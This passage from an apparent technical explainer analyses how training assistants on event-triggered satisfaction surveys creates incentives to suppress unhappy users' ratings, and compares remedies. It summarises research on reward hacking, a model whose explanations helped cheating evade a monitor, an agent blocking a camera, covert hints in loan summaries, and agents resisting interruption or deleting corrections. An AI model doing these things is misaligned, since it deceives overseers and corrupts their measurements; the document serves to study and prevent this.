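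R = r(last step) + γ × r(end) + γ² × r(end) + … = r(last step) + γ × r(end) / (1 − γ)

Here r(end) is the learned reward for each step after the episode ends, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, every step before the end earns 1, and r(end) is also 1, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 whether the episode stops after two steps or 200, so the agent gains nothing by ending it earlier or later.

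The program learns r(end) by comparing how the expert's episodes end with how its own do. On a task that a simulated robot arm had to finish quickly, the unrepaired method failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while the repaired one learned the task. According to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), the repair has practical drawbacks because it turns a task of limited length into an endless one and requires extra code to add the end states.

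Both studies predate the way companies now train language models, which often gives one reward to a whole response. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, for example, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) sampled 16 responses to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. A response in this set-up doesn't earn extra reward for each additional step. But the old problem returns if a company trains on whole conversations and some have no rating, because it must again decide what value to assign to an ending without a reward.

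The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which learns from the user's next message, has no reward to assign. For each word *y* of an answer, it compares two probabilities from the same model:

signal = log [ P(*y* | conversation and the user's next message) / P(*y* | conversation) ]

If the user asks for a more direct answer, filler words in the earlier answer look less likely in light of that request, and training makes them rarer. The model still learns nothing from an answer that ends the conversation.

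### Scoring silence at the predicted rating

For a company that does train on ratings, a natural remedy is to give each silent session the rating its user would probably have given. Let *h* be the complete log of a session, including the user's last message, and let V(*h*) be the average rating that all users with that log would give if asked. As before, Y is the rating and T is 1 if the session gets one. The reward is Y for a rated session and V(*h*) for a silent one, so:

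E[reward | *h*] = P(T = 1 | *h*) × E[Y | *h*, T = 1] + P(T = 0 | *h*) × V(*h*)

Assume that among users with the same log, those who rate are as happy on average as those who don't. Then E[Y | *h*, T = 1] equals V(*h*), and the right-hand side reduces to V(*h*) however likely a rating is. Triggering or preventing the prompt therefore no longer changes the expected reward. Better answers still increase it, because the average of V(*h*) over all sessions is the full score.

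In the running example, 700 users would give a 5 and 300 would give a 2. At first, the company has ratings from 420 of the satisfied users and 60 of the dissatisfied ones. The table shows the average reward under three ways of scoring missing ratings.

| Score for a silent session | At the start | After all bad sessions go silent |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the rated sessions | 4.625 | 5.0 |
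| The average over all users, 4.1 | 4.35 | 4.48 |
| The correct prediction for each session | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The first row gives the same result as discarding silent sessions. The second row is better, but hiding an unhappy customer still replaces a rating of 2 with one of 4.1. Only a predictor that can tell good sessions from bad ones removes the incentive to move the trigger, and it can't learn this from event-triggered ratings alone if unhappy users rarely give any. It also needs ratings from a random sample of sessions, such as those a clock-timed survey collects.

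Even a good predictor makes mistakes, and training can exploit them. If the predictor is too generous by e(*h*) for sessions with log *h*, then under the same assumption:

E[reward | *h*] = V(*h*) + P(T = 0 | *h*) × e(*h*)

Suppose a refund has failed and the customer would give a 2, but a confident closing message leads the predictor to estimate 4.5. If 90% of such sessions get no rating, the average reward is 2 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 4.25. If only 20% get no rating, it is 2.5. The assistant again gains by keeping these customers from answering, and also by writing messages that make the predictor overestimate their ratings.

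Wong and colleagues studied a related case, in which a monitor penalises a model for cheating on programming tasks. Artificial monitors with random errors suppressed cheating at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors give the model no pattern to learn. When the monitor was a language model, the share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and these explanations made the monitor slightly more likely to miss the cheating. A rating predictor is a different kind of model, but the result suggests that a company should retest its predictor after training the assistant against it.

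Statistics offers a way to cancel the predictor's errors. The company picks sessions at random as they begin, with a known probability *q*, and gets a clock-timed rating from each. Let D be 1 for the picked sessions and 0 for the others, and let G be the predictor's guess:

reward = G + (D / *q*) × (Y − G)

Because D averages *q* whatever happens in the session, the expected reward is G + E[Y | *h*] − G = E[Y | *h*], even if the guess is badly wrong. With *q* at 10% in the refund example, nine sessions in ten get a reward of 4.5 and the tenth gets 4.5 + 10 × (2 − 4.5) = −20.5, for an average of 2. Swings that large make training noisy. The formula also fails if many of the picked users don't answer. A company could instead train only on the picked sessions, which is simpler but leaves it a tenth of the sessions.

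### Where indifference comes from, and the objections to it

The idea of compensating a system for an event it might otherwise try to control comes from work on shutting down dangerous AI. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator unless it is indifferent to the outcome. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an indifferent agent that has no motive to manipulate how people teach it their values.

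Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. An outdoor trip is then worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners care more about the boxes outside. Orseau and Armstrong note that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data would probably introduce another bias. Discarding sessions without feedback has a similar effect.

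Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as part of the task. They prove that Q-learning then still learns the right behaviour, because it values each state by the best action available there. Sarsa, a similar method that uses the action actually taken next, needs a small modification. Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* (2017) summarises the approach roughly as updating the agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected, which is also what scoring a silent session at its predicted rating does.

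*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example closer to surveys. A robot at a concert hands out wristbands meant for adults, then earns a point for each drink it sells to someone wearing one. Giving everybody a wristband earns it 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to guests who look old enough. Like a survey trigger, getting a wristband is an event that the robot can influence and that determines what it earns later. One of the paper's remedies adds a correction that cancels the robot's gain from handing out extra wristbands.

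They also point out that such a correction isn't stable. The agent would lose nothing by deleting it, so an agent that can edit its own training set-up has no reason to leave it in place. This matters little for a support bot but could matter for a coding agent with access to the training code.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises two further objections. If the compensation matches only what the agent expects once it has reached the point where people can shut it down, a tiny reward for avoiding that point is enough to make the agent avoid it. If the compensation makes the agent exactly indifferent, nothing determines which option it picks. An assistant that is indifferent to whether a survey appears could likewise start ending chats early because of a bonus of 0.01 for each message it saves. This would change the survey's timing and the dashboard score, even though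 the assistant had no motive to move the survey.

### Counting only effects that bypass the trigger

Another approach leaves the trigger in the system's world but gives no credit for changing it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply this to what they call *delicate* parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. Let *a* be the action the agent is considering, *d* a default action and Z the delicate part. The agent maximises:

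E[ U(*a*, Z as under *d*) ]

The path-specific objective is the value U would have if the agent did *a* but Z developed as it would have after *d*. In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates its plan as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

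For a survey, *a* is the assistant's answer, *d* might be the answer an older version would have given, and Z is whether and when the prompt appears. Suppose a new version turns 50 of the 300 bad sessions into good ones but also keeps every remaining unhappy user from rating. The observed score rises from 4.625 to 5.0. Under the path-specific objective, the old prompts still apply, so the ratings are 430 fives and 50 twos, and the score rises only to 4.69, entirely because of the 50 improved sessions.

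However, the objective registers only 10 of the 50 improvements, because the old rule reached only 20% of the bad sessions. The system would earn no credit for helping users who never see the rating question, such as those who answer "No" on Copilot Studio's default path. A path-specific objective removes the incentive to change who gets the survey but keeps the default's existing bias.

The objective is also hard to compute. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that experiments alone can't measure this kind of quantity, except for effects that take only one step. The difficulty comes from any variable that lies both on a path that should count and on one that shouldn't. For example, a customer's relief at an answer raises the rating and also produces the "thanks" that triggers the survey. Calculating the objective requires using the relief caused by the new answer for the rating and the relief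 caused by the old answer for the trigger, in the same person and conversation. A company can show the two answers to different customers, but it can never see how one customer would have reacted to both.

The paper suggests three approximations. A company could simulate the conversation under a trusted default assistant, though this depends on how realistic the simulated customer is. It could use a rule of thumb for how the trigger usually behaves, such as the past rate of "thanks" after each message. Or it could hold the trigger fixed. For surveys, a company can do this in practice by showing the prompt on a fixed schedule. The actual trigger is then the same as the default one, so the company doesn't need to estimate it.

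Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested all three in the simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues. The objective slowed the drift in users' interests without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But interests drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. An assistant trained this way might likewise accidentally change who gets the survey.

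### Judging each message without waiting for the outcome

Short optimisation horizons take away the reward for setting up a later event. In the *MONA* method of Farquhar and colleagues, introduced earlier, the agent picks the action with the highest value of:

immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's advance estimate of how useful the action will be. For a support bot, a judge could read the conversation so far and the proposed message, then estimate whether the message will help solve the problem.

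Of the three experiments, a small grid game is most like a survey trigger, because the agent can tamper with the sensor that ends the game. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. With the shortest horizon and good approval, it pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but it cheated again when the horizon was too long.

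In a second experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It did not learn to do this under *MONA*. The hints returned when the researchers had a frozen copy of a model finish the task and based approval on the score of its decision, because the summary could then influence that copy.

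Good approval may be hard to automate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approval used in the original grid game experiment with a learned predictor. In the original team's released results, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases, while *MONA* with perfect approval led to no cheating and to the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath's best run with the learned predictor also showed no cheating, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent was probably undertrained. An agent that seldom finishes the task also has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the learned predictor prevents it.

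The method misses tricks that fit in one message, and it also rules out strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of the time because they thought better monitoring was enough. The method suits a survey best when the trigger depends on a long build-up, such as steering a conversation over ten messages towards a cheerful goodbye.

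### Limiting the weight of ratings

Many companies would find it easier to keep the ratings in training and make them count for less. Suppose the reward is (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × rating, where graders who never see the survey measure quality. A trick that raises the rating by *g* and lowers quality by *c* pays when:

*w* × *g* > (1 − *w*) × *c*, or *w* > *c* / (*c* + *g*)

An abrupt goodbye that raises the feedback score by 0.3 and lowers quality by 0.1 increases the total reward only if *w* is above 0.25. But asking "Did that solve it?" only after easy answers barely lowers quality, so it increases the total reward at any weight above zero. This may partly explain why goodbyes nearly tripled in Meta's moderate version, where hearts had a weight of only 0.1. Requiring a minimum level of helpfulness, as Han and colleagues proposed, has the same gap, because it doesn't prevent tricks that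 leave helpfulness intact.

Training procedures also commonly charge the model for moving away from its original behaviour, at a rate β. For a single choice between using a trick and not using it, the best policy under this charge is:

new odds of the trick = old odds × e^(gain / β)

A KL penalty discourages a model from drifting away from the original model during training, and its coefficient β sets how strongly. Suppose the original model used the trick 1% of the time and the trick gains 0.5 in reward. With β = 0.5, training raises its use to 2.7%, and with a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, to 60%. The penalty limits how often the model uses the trick, but it also slows real improvements that gain the same reward. Wong and colleagues applied such a penalty throughout training, and their model still learned to cheat.

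### Keeping ratings out of training

The surest way to keep training from rewarding a model for moving the trigger is not to train on the survey ratings at all, as Anthropic promises for its Claude Code survey. A company that does this needs another source of reward, such as payment records or graders who read conversations without knowing whether a survey appeared. It also has to rule out indirect uses of the ratings, such as fine-tuning a model on conversations that received a 5 or using a reward model that learned from the ratings.

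Choosing which version to release by survey score can still select for the same habits. Suppose a company builds ten versions without using ratings, then releases the one with the highest survey score. The versions' true quality and the amount by which they inflate their scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so the observed scores have a standard deviation of about 0.14. The highest of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is 0.22 points here. Half of that advantage is better service and half is inflation. If each new generation is also built without ratings, starts from the last winner and varies as much as before, five releases would add about half a point of inflation.

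Comparing versions on a score they can't influence fixes this. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt did the equivalent in the recommender simulation by applying the path-specific correction to the scores that decided which systems were kept. A company can base release decisions on a survey of randomly chosen sessions, timed by the clock, and keep the event-triggered ratings only for the dashboard.

The more ambitious remedies also depend on that survey, so it makes sense to set it up before changing the training objective. If a company has plenty of clock-timed ratings, training on those alone may be enough. The table compares the options.

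| Remedy | How it treats the trigger | What can still go wrong | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value for the end state (Kostrikov and colleagues) | Ending is no longer worth zero by default | The learned value may be wrong, and who gets rated can still matter | Examples of when a good session ends |
| Predicted rating for silent sessions | A prompt doesn't change the expected reward if predictions are right | The assistant can exploit the predictor's errors | Ratings from a random sample to train the predictor |
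| Predicted rating with a random check | Prediction errors cancel on average | Noisy training, and bias if the chosen users don't answer | A random draw at the start and a clock-timed survey |
| Path-specific objective (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt) | Changes to the trigger earn no credit | It keeps the default's bias and allows side effects | A model of what would have happened under a default answer |
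| Short horizon with approval (*MONA*) | Earlier messages earn nothing for a later prompt | Tricks within one message, and lost performance | A judge who doesn't see outcomes |
| Low weight or a helpfulness minimum | Moving the trigger earns less | Tricks that don't reduce quality still pay | A measure of quality separate from the survey |
| No ratings in training | Training earns nothing from the trigger | Release decisions can still favour inflated scores | Another source of reward, and a separate score for choosing versions |
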